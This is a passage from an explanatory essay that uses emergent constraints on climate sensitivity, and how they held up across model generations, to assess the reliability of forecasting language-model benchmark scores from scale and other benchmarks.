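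Caldwell and colleagues' arithmetic would also work here, because it applies to any sum of parts. AgentBench averages scores from eight environments, which include a command line, databases, a card game and household tasks. Suppose that half of an agent score comes from code tasks and half from games, and that each half has a weight of 0.6. A coding benchmark with correlations of 0.8 with the code tasks and 0.3 with the games would have a total correlation of 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66. A trivia benchmark with a correlation of 0.55 with both halves would also reach 0.66, but only the coding benchmark would get most of its correlation from the tasks that the explanation is about.

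As in climate science, many wrong explanations could pass this check, because general ability accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores, as clouds do for ECS. Experiments are a better test, and AI developers can run them on the kind of system they want to predict.

One kind of experiment is a controlled training series, in which models differ in a single respect. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the same data in the same order, so differences between them come almost entirely from size. If a predictor and a target rise together in such a series, differences in training data can't be the reason, but size could still be raising both without either skill contributing to the other.

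An experiment that changes coding skill directly would separate these possibilities. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, train one further on code, and then test both on HumanEval and on agent tasks. If coding skill drives agent performance, the agent score should rise by about as much as the fitted law predicts from the gain on HumanEval. Extra training on something unrelated, such as poetry, should barely change the agent score. Meta's CodeLlama models come close to this experiment, and comparing them with Llama 2 models of the same size would show which other scores changed along with coding skill.

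These experiments resemble the parameter changes that Williamson and colleagues recommend for climate models. Here too, a relationship that holds across versions of one model may depend on how that model was built. Developers can also afford to run large numbers of experiments only on small models, so they would have to assume that the mechanism still works in the largest systems.

The alternative is to predict without an explanation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) uses a neural network to predict the performance of language models and reports a mean error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for conventional fitted curves. However, the network's predictions come with no explanation that anyone could check against knowledge of how models learn. The conventional curves don't contain much of a mechanism either, since their S shape mainly reflects the limits of the scoring scale.

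The network's lower error is a good reason to prefer it for models that evaluators can test soon after release. It is a weaker reason for capabilities that nobody can test yet, or for models far stronger than those the network was trained on. The water vapour functions went wrong in this situation, and the researchers could correct them because they knew how vapour depends on temperature. A forecaster whose neural network drifted in the same way would have no comparable knowledge, and might not notice the drift until stronger models arrived.

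## Correlations that come from what the models share

A predictor can have a plausible mechanism and still mislead if every model simplifies the same process in the same way. The models then agree on how the predictor relates to the target only because they share the simplification. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, argue that simple shared assumptions make strong relationships more likely, and they advise researchers who find a strong relationship to check how varied their models are.

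### One formula in many models

One of their examples is soil carbon. Microbes break down dead plants faster in warm soil, which releases CO2. In 2013 Cox and colleagues reported a very strong relationship across CMIP5 models between how much faster atmospheric CO2 grows in warm tropical years and how much carbon tropical land loses per degree of long-term warming.

Many of these models calculate the microbes' CO2 release with similar temperature formulas. Suppose they all multiplied it by a fixed factor q for every 10°C of warming and differed only in q. With q = 2, the release rises by 7% in a year that is 1°C warmer than usual and by 32% in a century that is 4°C warmer. With q = 3, the figures are 12% and 55%. Both figures depend only on q, so all the models would lie on one smooth curve with no scatter. A researcher who measured 7% on the real Earth would confidently predict a 32% long-term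 rise. The real rise would be lower if the easily decomposed carbon ran out after a few decades, but the plot would not show this.

The real models are less uniform than this, but they may still be too similar. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study by Todd-Brown and colleagues, who found that a simple function of soil temperature and plant growth could account for most of the soil carbon in the CMIP5 models but did not match the carbon in real soils. The 2013 constraint may therefore do little more than calibrate a formula the models share.

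### Versions of a single model

Climate scientists can create this situation on purpose by running many versions of one climate model with different parameter values. All the versions have the same structure, so any differences between them, in today's climate or in the future, come from the changed parameters. Correlations between present and future are therefore easy to find.

In 2005, Piani and colleagues used a large collection of such versions to find patterns in the simulated climate that correlated with ECS, then estimated the real ECS from observations of those patterns. The collection was large enough that chance correlations were not a concern. But when Sanderson later used the relationships to predict the ECS of CMIP models, the predictions were inaccurate.

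Researchers can find many constraints in the versions of one model, but no version satisfies all of them at once. For example, McNeall and colleagues found that the parameter values that best reproduce the Amazon rainforest differ from those that best reproduce the Indonesian forests. No single setting gets both right, which points to a structural error, a fault in how the model represents a process that adjusting its parameters cannot fix. A researcher who chose the setting using the Amazon alone would not notice the error.

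A relationship found across different models can also fail among versions of a single model. The mixing index of Sherwood and colleagues, for example, was less effective in such sets. In some of these sets, ECS varied mainly with deep storm clouds or mid-level clouds, whereas the index concerns low clouds. Low clouds may dominate the spread in ECS across CMIP5 because they are the most uncertain in reality, or because modelling centres have not varied the other clouds enough.

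Researchers can test a relationship found among versions of one model on the wider CMIP collection, but they have no wider collection for testing a relationship found across CMIP. If the CMIP models share a simple formula for some process and differ only in its settings, they are in effect versions of one model. Counting the models in the archive would then greatly overstate the evidence.

### An ocean with one layer and with two

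Sanderson and colleagues used a one-layer and a two-layer ocean model to demonstrate the problem. These are much like the one-box and two-box models behind the constraint on ECS from temperature variability.

They created 50 versions of each by varying the parameters. In every run, the extra heating grew by 0.05 watts per square metre each year for 140 years, with some random noise, then stayed at about 7 watts per square metre for another 140 years. The increase roughly corresponds to CO2 rising by 1% a year until it has quadrupled.

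In both collections, a version's warming at year 70 predicted its warming at year 140, but it strongly predicted warming at year 280 only in the one-layer collection. The feedback parameter λ, the heat the planet sheds per degree, was a nearly perfect predictor with one layer and a weak one with two. Ψ, the measure of temperature variability from the previous section, strongly predicted later warming with one layer. With two, it was a weaker predictor at year 140 and had little or no relationship with warming at year 280.

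The reason is visible in the equations. Without the noise, and once the early adjustment is over, the one-layer model gives

warming at year 70 ≈ (0.05/λ) × (70 − C/λ)

warming at year 280 ≈ 7/λ

where C is the heat capacity of the layer. C matters a little at year 70, but λ mostly determines both values, so they rise and fall together. A second layer adds parameters that affect the two dates differently. The table shows three models with parameter values from within the ranges that Sanderson and colleagues used. (The two-layer figures ignore the small heat capacity of the surface layer.)

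| Model | λ | Warming at year 70 | At year 140 | At year 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.5 | 2.0 K | 4.3 K | 4.7 K |
| Two layers, little heat passed down | 1.3 | 2.0 K | 4.0 K | 4.2 K |
| Two layers, much heat passed down | 0.5 | 2.0 K | 5.1 K | 8.4 K |

Warming at year 70 does not distinguish these models. A researcher who had only one-layer models and observed 2.0 K of warming at year 70 on a real planet would conclude that the warming at year 280 must be between about 4.4 and 5.0 K. If the planet had a deep ocean like the one in the last row, this estimate would be precise but badly wrong.

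### Which constraints are most exposed

Sanderson and colleagues sort emergent constraints into three kinds, according to how similar the predictor and the target are.

| Kind | What it uses | Example | How a shared error gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The same quantity earlier and later, under similar conditions | Recent warming as a predictor of warming under further CO2 increases | A process that hardly matters today becomes important later |
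| Process | The strength of one process that controls the target | The mixing index and ECS | All models misrepresent the process, or vary too little in others |
| Substitution | The response to one disturbance in place of the response to another | Ψ and ECS | Errors can affect either response, and different processes may control the two |

Persistence constraints are the least exposed to this problem. A model that warms too fast will probably continue to do so, and researchers don't need to know why. These constraints can still fail, however. For instance, models with too much CO2 in today's atmosphere tend to have too much later, but only one CMIP5 model included the effect of nitrogen shortage on plant growth. If nitrogen doesn't limit growth now but does later, plants will absorb less CO2 than the relationship implies.

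A constraint can also change type when conditions change. In the toy model, using warming at year 70 to predict warming at year 140 is persistence, because the heating keeps rising at the same rate. Extending the prediction to year 280 is substitution, because the heating has stopped rising by then, even though the predictor and target are both still global warming.

Substitution constraints have the most ways to go wrong, but not all of them are bad. The well-established snow albedo constraint is a substitution constraint by this definition, since it uses the seasons in place of climate change. It works because snow responds to both in much the same way.

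In the published reviews of this article, one anonymous referee objected to its main argument, saying that missing processes were a fault of the climate models and that a constraint could only improve on what the models already gave. Sanderson and colleagues replied that an average over models is not presented as precise, whereas a constraint comes with a narrow range that does not account for errors the models share. The toy example supports them. Before any constraint, the one-layer models gave warming at year 280 of about 3.5 to 14 K, a range that included the correct answer of 8.4 K (last row of the table), and the constraint excluded it.

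### Scale as a common cause in language models

Nearly all language models also share one design, the Transformer, and developers train them on similar internet text. Larger models with more training score higher on nearly every benchmark, so scale makes benchmark scores correlate even if the skills they test are unrelated.

A partial correlation estimates how much of a correlation is left after removing the effect of such a cause. For two benchmarks X and Y, and scale S measured as the logarithm of training compute, it is

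partial r = (r_XY − r_XS × r_YS) / √((1 − r_XS²) × (1 − r_YS²))

If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with S and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the observed correlation is 0.85, their partial correlation controlling for S is 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21.

X adds little to a prediction of Y once compute is known. X alone, with a correlation of 0.85, accounts for 72% of the variation in Y. Compute alone accounts for 81%, and adding X raises that only to about 82%. With 30 independent models, the partial correlation of 0.21 between X and Y, controlling for compute, would not be statistically significant, since the usual test requires about 0.37.

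The calculation assumes that the researcher knows the compute, which developers of leading models usually don't publish. Controlling for a rough estimate removes only part of the effect of scale. If the two benchmarks have no direct link and a tenth of the variation in the recorded compute is error, the partial correlation is about 0.30 instead of zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a shared skill.

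### Does a general factor measure ability or size?

Kearns studied this problem in a master's thesis, using 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters. Size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. When Kearns correlated the residuals, the average fell to 0.48. The remaining correlation may come from shared abilities or from aspects of scale not captured by the number of parameters, such as the amount of training text.

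Kearns also used factor analysis, which resembles the principal component analysis in observational scaling laws but allows each task its own error. A standard version found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor was more strongly related to the logarithm of the number of parameters than any other factor was (R² = 0.47). Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for model size and that a single general ability in these models is illusory.

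The alternative in the thesis has five capabilities, each of which can depend on model size, and uses S-shaped curves to relate them to scores. With this approach, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Kearns links them to simple tasks such as counting objects, to tasks that need reasoning or a feel for language, and to tasks with many steps to keep track of.

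This is weaker evidence against a general ability than it seems. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curves but without size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The switch to S-shaped curves therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the pattern. An R² of 0.47 also means slightly more than half of the variation in the original factor was not explained by the number of parameters.

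The fit measures are mixed as well. The table compares the two versions with S-shaped curves.

| Measure | Without size | With size | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (improvement over a model with no relationships) | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
| RMSEA (error, adjusted for complexity) | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
| SRMR (typical error in the correlations) | 0.011 | 0.014 | Lower |
| AIC (fit, with a penalty for extra coefficients) | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |
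| BIC (the same with a larger penalty) | 222,703 | 219,439 | Lower |

AIC and BIC favor including size, and the other three favor leaving it out. The results probably differ because the version with size must also reproduce the link between size and each of the 19 tasks, with only five extra coefficients. The differences in the first three measures are small, and both versions fit acceptably by the usual standards.

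The test on held-out tasks is the most relevant result for forecasters. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fit a line from those capabilities to scores on the left-out task, using the 80% of models that did worst on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error, on a logit-like scale, was 3.561 for size alone, 1.473 for principal components and 1.156 for the capabilities that take size into account.

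The last method was therefore the most accurate on average, but its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and chance alone would produce 12 or more about 18% of the time. Most of the difference in the averages comes from one task about sequences of events, where the error was 5.879 for the last method and 10.087 for principal components. Without that task, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Both methods clearly predicted better than size alone, so the benchmarks contain information that the number of parameters does not. The evidence that separating size from capability improves predictions is only suggestive.

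Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, use the same leaderboard but reach a different conclusion from Kearns. They analysed answers to individual questions by over 4,000 models on six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor that affects every question, plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that the general factor rises strongly with size, but they call it real because it reappeared when they repeated the analysis with different random samples of questions.

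Repeated sampling shows that the factor doesn't depend on a few odd questions. But it can't rule out that the factor is just a proxy for scale, since a proxy would reappear just as reliably. The two papers therefore disagree more about what to call the factor than about the data.

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how much each factor rises when a model has ten times as many parameters, controlling for who submitted the model and how it was tuned. The general factor rose by 1.05 units. The specific factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, rose by 0.52, and the other five specific factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. Most of the gain from size on a typical benchmark therefore comes from the general factor. The specific factor for BIG-Bench Hard fell by 0.05 and was unrelated to any tuning method. Kearns's 19 tasks all come from that benchmark, which may be a poor place to look for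 distinct abilities.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliable these slopes are. A value near 1 means the slope is much the same everywhere, and 0.5 means its variation is about as large as the slope itself. The value was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for a slope fitted to raw benchmark scores. The gap exaggerates the advantage of the general factor, because the first figure measures variation between samples of questions and the second measures variation between benchmarks, model designs, contributors and tuning methods. Hardy and colleagues warn that the two are not interchangeable. Still, a forecaster can learn from the 0.53 that an average scaling curve for raw scores is a poor guide to any particular benchmark or kind of model.

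### When a common cause is good enough

A forecaster could argue that prediction doesn't require the skills to be linked. If scale raises two benchmarks together, and keeps raising them in the same proportion, one will predict the other either way. Observational scaling laws don't need a direct link either. They even allow for a more efficient training recipe, provided that it improves all the benchmarks the way extra compute would.

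The reply fails when a change in training alters how much scale improves each capability. The coefficients in Cai and colleagues' framework with family effects suggest how large the problem could be. Ignoring the term that combines data and size, extra training text raises maths about twice as much as common sense, while a larger model raises maths about half as much as common sense. A line from common sense to maths would therefore be about four times as steep for developers who use their compute on text as for those who use it on size. A line fitted to one group would predict the other poorly, even though compute is the common cause in both.

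Tuning after the initial training can push two benchmarks in opposite directions. Hardy and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, those with a chat template (a fixed format for conversations, which usually indicates instruction tuning) were 1.82 units higher on the specific factor for following instructions but 1.03 units lower on the one for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. They were also 0.22 units lower on the general factor. Both benchmarks could rise together in a population of untuned models of different sizes, and a forecaster who fitted a line to that population would predict a gain on MuSR from tuning, whereas these results suggest a loss. The study compared models that different people had tuned in different ways, so the tuning may not be the only cause of the differences. The MuSR figure was also only moderately reliable, at 0.47.

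The leaderboard behind both papers closed in March 2025, and its organisers said that its benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agent skills of newer models. Neither paper therefore shows what happens to these relationships when developers put a large share of their compute into reasoning training. The ocean models suggest how the relationships could fail. Developers of the older base models mostly varied model size and the amount of training text, so benchmark scores rose along nearly one dimension, as warming did in the one-layer models. Reasoning training adds another dimension, so two models with the same score on an older benchmark may now differ widely on a harder task. A forecaster can check for this by fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning training and comparing the slopes.

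## What happened when new generations of models arrived

A new generation of climate models is a fairer test of an emergent relationship than any statistic from the old generation, because nobody could have chosen the predictor to suit models that did not exist yet. Climate scientists have run this test on two batches of ECS constraints, after CMIP5 replaced CMIP3 and after CMIP6 replaced CMIP5. AI researchers can run it every few months, when new models are released.

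### From CMIP3 to CMIP5

Caldwell and colleagues reviewed 19 constraints, five of which were older than the CMIP5 data. They calculated the predictors from those five for the CMIP5 models and correlated them with ECS again.

| Predictor | Original correlation with ECS | Correlation in CMIP5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the seasonal temperature cycle | 0.40 (17 models) | 0.35 (27 models) |
| Cloud cover in the tropics minus cloud cover in the southern mid-latitudes | −0.82 (18 models) | −0.60 (27 models) |
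| Energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere | −0.73 (13 models) | −0.22 (27 models) |
| Humidity in a dry tropical zone | −0.81 (16 models) | −0.26 (23 models) |
| Humidity in a moist tropical zone | 0.65 (16 models) | 0.15 (23 models) |

Only the second constraint passed. The first seems to have held, but its original correlation in CMIP1 was weak, and the correlation in CMIP3 had the opposite sign (−0.36).

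In 2012 Fasullo and Trenberth mapped the correlation between humidity and ECS across latitude and height in the CMIP3 models and based two constraints on the regions where it was strongest. In CMIP5 the correlation in the moist region disappeared, and the one in the dry region weakened and moved closer to the surface. The strongest correlation on such a map is usually strong partly by chance, and that part doesn't carry over to new models.

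The constraint that survived was an unlikely candidate. Volodin proposed it in 2008, after noticing that CMIP3 models with a high ECS had less cloud over the tropics and more over the southern mid-latitudes. He reasoned that cloud cover falls as the sea gets warmer towards the equator, and that the same mechanism might reduce it as the planet warms. Caldwell and colleagues call this logic dubious, because large-scale winds also affect cloud cover at each latitude.

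Later researchers offered a better explanation, though Caldwell and colleagues could not test it. Modellers adjust their models to match the observed brightness of the planet's clouds, so a model with too little cloud over warm seas must have too much over cold ones. In cold regions, models whose clouds turn to ice too easily tend to have a lower ECS, because warming turns that ice into liquid, which makes the clouds brighter and longer-lived. A constraint can therefore be partly right for a reason other than the one its proposer gave.

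Even in this successful case, the correlation is noisy. In the 12 CMIP3 models for which Caldwell and colleagues had complete data, Volodin's correlation was only −0.42, weaker than in the CMIP5 models that he had not seen.

### Eleven constraints in CMIP6

Schlund and colleagues tested 11 constraints on ECS that predate CMIP6, including Volodin's. They chose these 11 because an evaluation program they used already included them. They ran the same calculation with the same observations on 28 CMIP5 models and up to 42 CMIP6 models, so only the models changed.

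The table gives six of the results. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the predictor and ECS had no linear relationship.

| Predictor | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 | p in CMIP5 | p in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal response of low cloud to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.0001 |
| Volodin's cloud contrast | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| Response of low-cloud reflection to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.04 |
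| Large-scale mixing in the lower atmosphere (D) | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Variability of global temperature (Ψ) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.54 |
| Excess rain in the south-east Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.82 |

R² fell for ten of the 11 constraints. Eight passed the usual 5% significance test in CMIP5, and five passed it in CMIP6. One relationship, based on errors in simulated humidity, changed direction. Schlund and colleagues point out that five is still far more than chance would produce, since 11 useless predictors would pass about half a test between them. (The 11 are not independent, and neither are the models, so this comparison flatters the constraints a little.)

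From CMIP5 to CMIP6, the best estimate of ECS rose for 10 of the 11 constraints, with an average increase of 12% across all 11. The best estimates ranged from 2.97 to 3.88 K in CMIP5 and from 3.48 to 4.32 K in CMIP6. The 66% ranges were 51% wider on average. For example, the estimate from the low-cloud reflection constraint went from 3.72 ± 0.59 K to 4.32 ± 1.07 K.

The 51% overstates how much skill the constraints lost, because the models' own ECS values are more spread out in CMIP6. The published values for each model allow a rough separation of the two effects. With no constraint, a bell curve fitted to the models' ECS values gives a 66% range of about ±0.70 K for CMIP5 and ±1.08 K for the 37 CMIP6 models that have data on low-cloud reflection. In CMIP5 the constraint cut the range to ±0.59 K. The same proportional cut in CMIP6 would have given about ±0.9 K, but Schlund and colleagues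 got ±1.07 K, barely narrower than with no constraint. About two-thirds of the widening between CMIP5 and CMIP6 therefore comes from the greater disagreement between models and a third from the weaker relationship.

### The constraint that improved

Zhai and colleagues proposed the seasonal response of low cloud as a constraint in 2015. It measures how much low cloud over subtropical seas shrinks in the warm season, and models in which the cloud shrinks more tend to have a higher ECS. Its R² of 0.62 in CMIP6 was the best result in the test, although it had seemed useless in CMIP5.

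Schlund and colleagues traced the poor CMIP5 result to the choice of models. With 15 of the 16 CMIP5 models that Zhai and colleagues had used, R² was 0.38. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more, it dropped to 0.05. The published values show that three of the added models account for most of the drop. Two are from the American laboratory GFDL and one is from the French centre IPSL. All three combine a strong seasonal response with a low ECS of 2.4 to 2.6 K. Without these three, R² is 0.35.

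The CMIP6 result is less fragile. Three of the 25 models with data are versions of one model, CESM2, and all three have a strong cloud response and a high ECS. Counting only one of them lowers R² to 0.57, which is still the highest of the 11.

This is encouraging for the predictor, but not for anyone who relied on a line fitted to CMIP5. The slope is −0.16 K per unit of cloud response with all 26 CMIP5 models, −0.63 with the original 15, and −0.77 in CMIP6. The cloud response did carry information about ECS, but whether a researcher could have found this in 2015 depended on which models had the right data available.

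Knowing the mechanism behind a constraint helped only a little in predicting whether it would survive. Caldwell and colleagues had found four constraints credible by splitting up the correlations. Schlund and colleagues tested three of these in CMIP6, and two passed the 5% test, but D did not. Seven other constraints appear in both studies, and three of those passed, namely Volodin's, the small-scale mixing index S, and the sum S + D, which Caldwell and colleagues had rejected. The correlation for Ψ, the constraint with the most thorough theory behind it, vanished. Passing the credibility test clearly does not guarantee survival, though ten constraints are too few to show that the test is useless.

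### New cloud physics and unchanged predictors

The constraints assume that one process accounts for most of the spread in ECS between models. In CMIP3 and CMIP5, that process was the response of low clouds over subtropical seas, where air sinks. Most of the constraints target this response directly or indirectly.

Zelinka and colleagues linked the high ECS of some CMIP6 models partly to clouds over the Southern Ocean. Many of these clouds contain a mix of ice and supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point. If a model has a lot of ice in these clouds today, warming turns some of it into liquid, which makes the clouds reflect more sunlight and offsets some of the warming. Many CMIP6 models start with more liquid and less ice, so this offset is smaller and their ECS is higher. A predictor that measures subtropical clouds does not capture this change.

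The predictor in the reflection constraint, the change in low-cloud reflection per degree of sea warming, averages −0.54% in the CMIP5 models and −0.69% in the CMIP6 models. According to the line fitted to CMIP5, that difference should have raised the average ECS by 0.08 K, but the average rose by 0.50 K, from 3.28 to 3.78 K. Schlund and colleagues found that for all 11 constraints, the change from the CMIP5 average to the CMIP6 average did not follow the slope of the CMIP5 line.

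Schlund and colleagues fitted a new line to each generation. A stricter test keeps the old line and asks how well it predicts the new models, which is how AI researchers usually test a forecast. The CMIP5 line for low-cloud reflection is

ECS = 2.98 − 0.56 × response

with the response in per cent per degree. Its typical error (the root mean square) is 0.57 K for the CMIP5 models and 1.13 K for the 37 CMIP6 models. Someone who ignored clouds altogether and guessed the CMIP5 average of 3.28 K for every new model would have a typical error of 1.22 K. So the constraint beat an uninformed guess by about 7%.

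Part of the error is a uniform shift, since the new models' ECS is on average 0.42 K higher than the line predicts. Adding 0.42 K to every prediction would lower the typical error only to 1.05 K. Most of the error is scatter, meaning that models with similar subtropical clouds now have very different ECS values.

Schlund and colleagues also consider that some of the original correlations may have been coincidences or rested on too few models. Both are plausible, because relationships selected for being strong usually look weaker in new data, even if they are real. Either coincidence or the cloud explanation could account for the loss of correlation, but only the cloud explanation accounts for the upward shift in ECS.

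If the newer models represent clouds more realistically, the old constraints were overconfident, because the older models lacked processes that matter on Earth. If instead the high-ECS models are wrong, the old relationships may have been closer to the truth than the new ones. Schlund and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but they also cite evidence that the high-ECS models may overestimate future warming. They advise treating a constraint based on a single process, such as the snow albedo constraint, as an estimate of that process and not of ECS.

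### Constraints from observed warming

A predictor that responds to every feedback at once should still work when new models introduce a new one. Simulated global warming over recent decades is such a predictor. If a model has an unusual feedback over the Southern Ocean, that feedback affects both this warming and the warming the model projects.

According to Schlund and colleagues, Tokarska and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 by using the recent trend in global temperature to constrain the transient climate response, the warming when CO2 has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Tokarska's team got similar results from CMIP5 and CMIP6.

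The two-box energy balance shows why this target is easier. While CO2 is still rising, heat escapes both to space (λ) and to the deep ocean (γ), so the warming so far and the transient response are both roughly proportional to 1/(λ + γ). The eventual warming is proportional to 1/λ. For example, λ might be 1.2, γ 0.8 and the heating from doubled CO2 3.6 watts per square metre, with new cloud physics then lowering λ to 1.0.

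| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent warming (relative) | 1.00 | 1.11 | +11% |
| Transient climate response | 1.8 K | 2.0 K | +11% |
| ECS | 3.0 K | 3.6 K | +20% |
| A predictor based on subtropical clouds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Recent warming moves in step with the transient response and about half as much as ECS. The subtropical predictor doesn't move at all.

This approach depends on knowing what heated the planet in recent decades, and the cooling from pollution particles is uncertain. Some of the recent trend may also be natural variation, and feedbacks may change as the ocean slowly adjusts. Schlund and colleagues list these as reasons for caution. If every model had the same wrong estimate of the cooling from pollution, for example, the relationship could look equally strong in CMIP5 and CMIP6 and still give the wrong answer for the Earth.

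### Predictions published before the models

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By 1 September 2024 they had collected 20 newer models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has almost six times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2. They report that the predictions for the four "emergent" tasks were also accurate for the new models.

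This is better evidence than the tests on held-out models. It is also a stricter test than the CMIP6 comparison, because Ruan and colleagues did not refit the curve.

Some of the four tasks tested the fitted curves much more strictly than others. The curve for three-digit subtraction is so steep that any model with ten times the equivalent compute of the halfway point should score above 99%. A strong new model will match that prediction almost regardless of the curve's details. Word unscrambling is more informative. Its curve predicts a score of about 67% for a model with 30 times the equivalent compute of the smallest Llama 2 and about 85% for one with 100 times, so an error in the slope would show up clearly.

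The new models also resembled the old ones in the ways that matter most to the method. Four months is a short interval, and both of the named models belong to families already represented among the original 77. Ruan and colleagues' result is therefore like showing that an emergent constraint holds for additional CMIP5 models.

### Fitting on one quarter and testing on the next

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests the relationship between the compute used to pretrain a base model and the scores of models tuned from it over several successive periods. This is related to an observational scaling law but is not an example of one, because its predictor is compute rather than a set of benchmark scores. The researchers estimate the "capability boundary", the score that only the best 2% of tuned models exceed at a given level of compute, rather than a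 typical score.

They chose a boundary because people tune the same base model in many ways, with very different results, and a developer planning a budget wants to know what good tuning can achieve. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of a competition maths benchmark, and 42% on GPQA.

The researchers sorted open models from a public leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September, October to December, and January to March 2025. They fitted an S-shaped boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one. Their main measure, the coverage error, is the share of newer models below the old boundary minus the intended 98%. If 960 of 1,000 newer models are below it, the coverage is 96% and the error is −2 points. A negative error means that more than 2% of the newer models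 are above the old boundary.

On four of the six benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the error stayed within 2 points in every period. In the first test, too many new models beat the boundary on the maths benchmark and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The maths boundary kept rising over time.

The 2-point margin is less demanding than it sounds. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the error cannot exceed +2 points, even if the boundary is far too high. An error of −2 points means that twice as many models beat the boundary as intended. The researchers therefore also used a second measure, which penalizes a boundary for being too far from the scores. This measure was stable on the same four benchmarks.

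Averaged over all benchmarks and periods, the S-shaped curve had a calibration error of 2.2 points in the following period, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a single fixed boundary that ignored compute. Taking compute into account reduces the error, but a good part of the apparent stability exists because the best scores on these benchmarks changed little from one quarter to the next.

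The researchers also compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so no prediction fell outside the range used in the fit. Many of the newer models were probably new tunings of base models already in the earlier period. The result supports using such a curve for a few months within the range of compute already fitted, but it is weak evidence about larger models or longer gaps.

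### Do reasoning models resemble the new clouds?

In CMIP6, a process that the predictors did not measure raised the target in some models and left the predictors almost unchanged. Reasoning training could do the same to a capability forecast. The published formula for GSM8K predicts a model's score from seven other benchmarks, and it gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a score of 60%. Suppose its developer added reasoning training that raised the GSM8K score to 90% and left the other seven scores unchanged. The formula would still predict 60%. A forecaster who explained the difference by scale would have to assume about seven times as much compute.

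The comparison is inexact because a predictor made of benchmark scores can reflect part of the change. If the same training also raised HumanEval by 20 points, the prediction would rise to 72%, accounting for 12 of the 30 points gained. Pre-training compute reflects none of the change because it excludes everything a developer does after the base model is finished.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers some evidence that tuning breaks the relationship. Untuned base models already score close to the boundary on the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, but far below it on the maths benchmark and IFEval, so scores there depend heavily on tuning. The boundary moved only on those two benchmarks. As with the clouds, the old relationship failed only where the changing process contributes a lot to the target.

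Reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation, though. The clearest failure came in the first test, on models released from July to September 2024, but the first reasoning models appeared only at the end of that period. Ordinary improvements in tuning were apparently enough to move the boundary. The researchers say that a new training recipe or architecture could raise it further at the same compute. They then evaluated some 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families. For maths, they examined new families separately from new tunings of old ones, which is the right comparison because a new family is more likely to come with a new recipe.

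A forecaster's next step depends on whether the new models share a uniform shift or scatter more widely. If the shift is uniform, a few measurements are enough to correct the curve. Suppose that residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale and that five independent reasoning models score 1.8 above the old curve on average. The average shift then has a standard error of about 0.2, and the forecaster can move the curve up. If the new models scatter more widely, which is closer to what happened to the low-cloud constraint in CMIP6, moving the curve barely helps, and the forecaster needs a new predictor that measures what the training changed.

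It takes more models to tell the two cases apart than to estimate the shift, because five residuals give only a rough estimate of the scatter and almost no information about whether the slope has changed. For benchmarks that are easy to run, leaderboards can supply results for enough models within months. For targets that are harder to measure, such as METR's time horizon, evaluators may have tested only a handful of models trained with the new recipe by the time the next one comes out.

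## Noise in the predictor and the width of the error bars

Even when an emergent relationship holds in new models, the estimate it gives depends on how the researcher treats measurement error. The standard calculation allows for error in the observation of the Earth but treats each model's predictor value as exact. That value usually comes from a few decades of simulation, and a second run of the same model, started from slightly different weather, would give a slightly different value. Climate scientists call this internal variability.

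### Why noise flattens the line

Noise in the target moves the dots up and down at random, which makes the slope less certain but doesn't push it in any particular direction. Noise in the predictor moves the dots sideways and makes the fitted line too flat. Some of the models at the far right of the graph are there partly by luck, so their ECS is lower than the true line would give at that position. At the far left, the same effect makes ECS too high. Statisticians call this regression dilution. If the noise is independent of everything else,

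fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the models' true predictor values and N is the variance of the noise.

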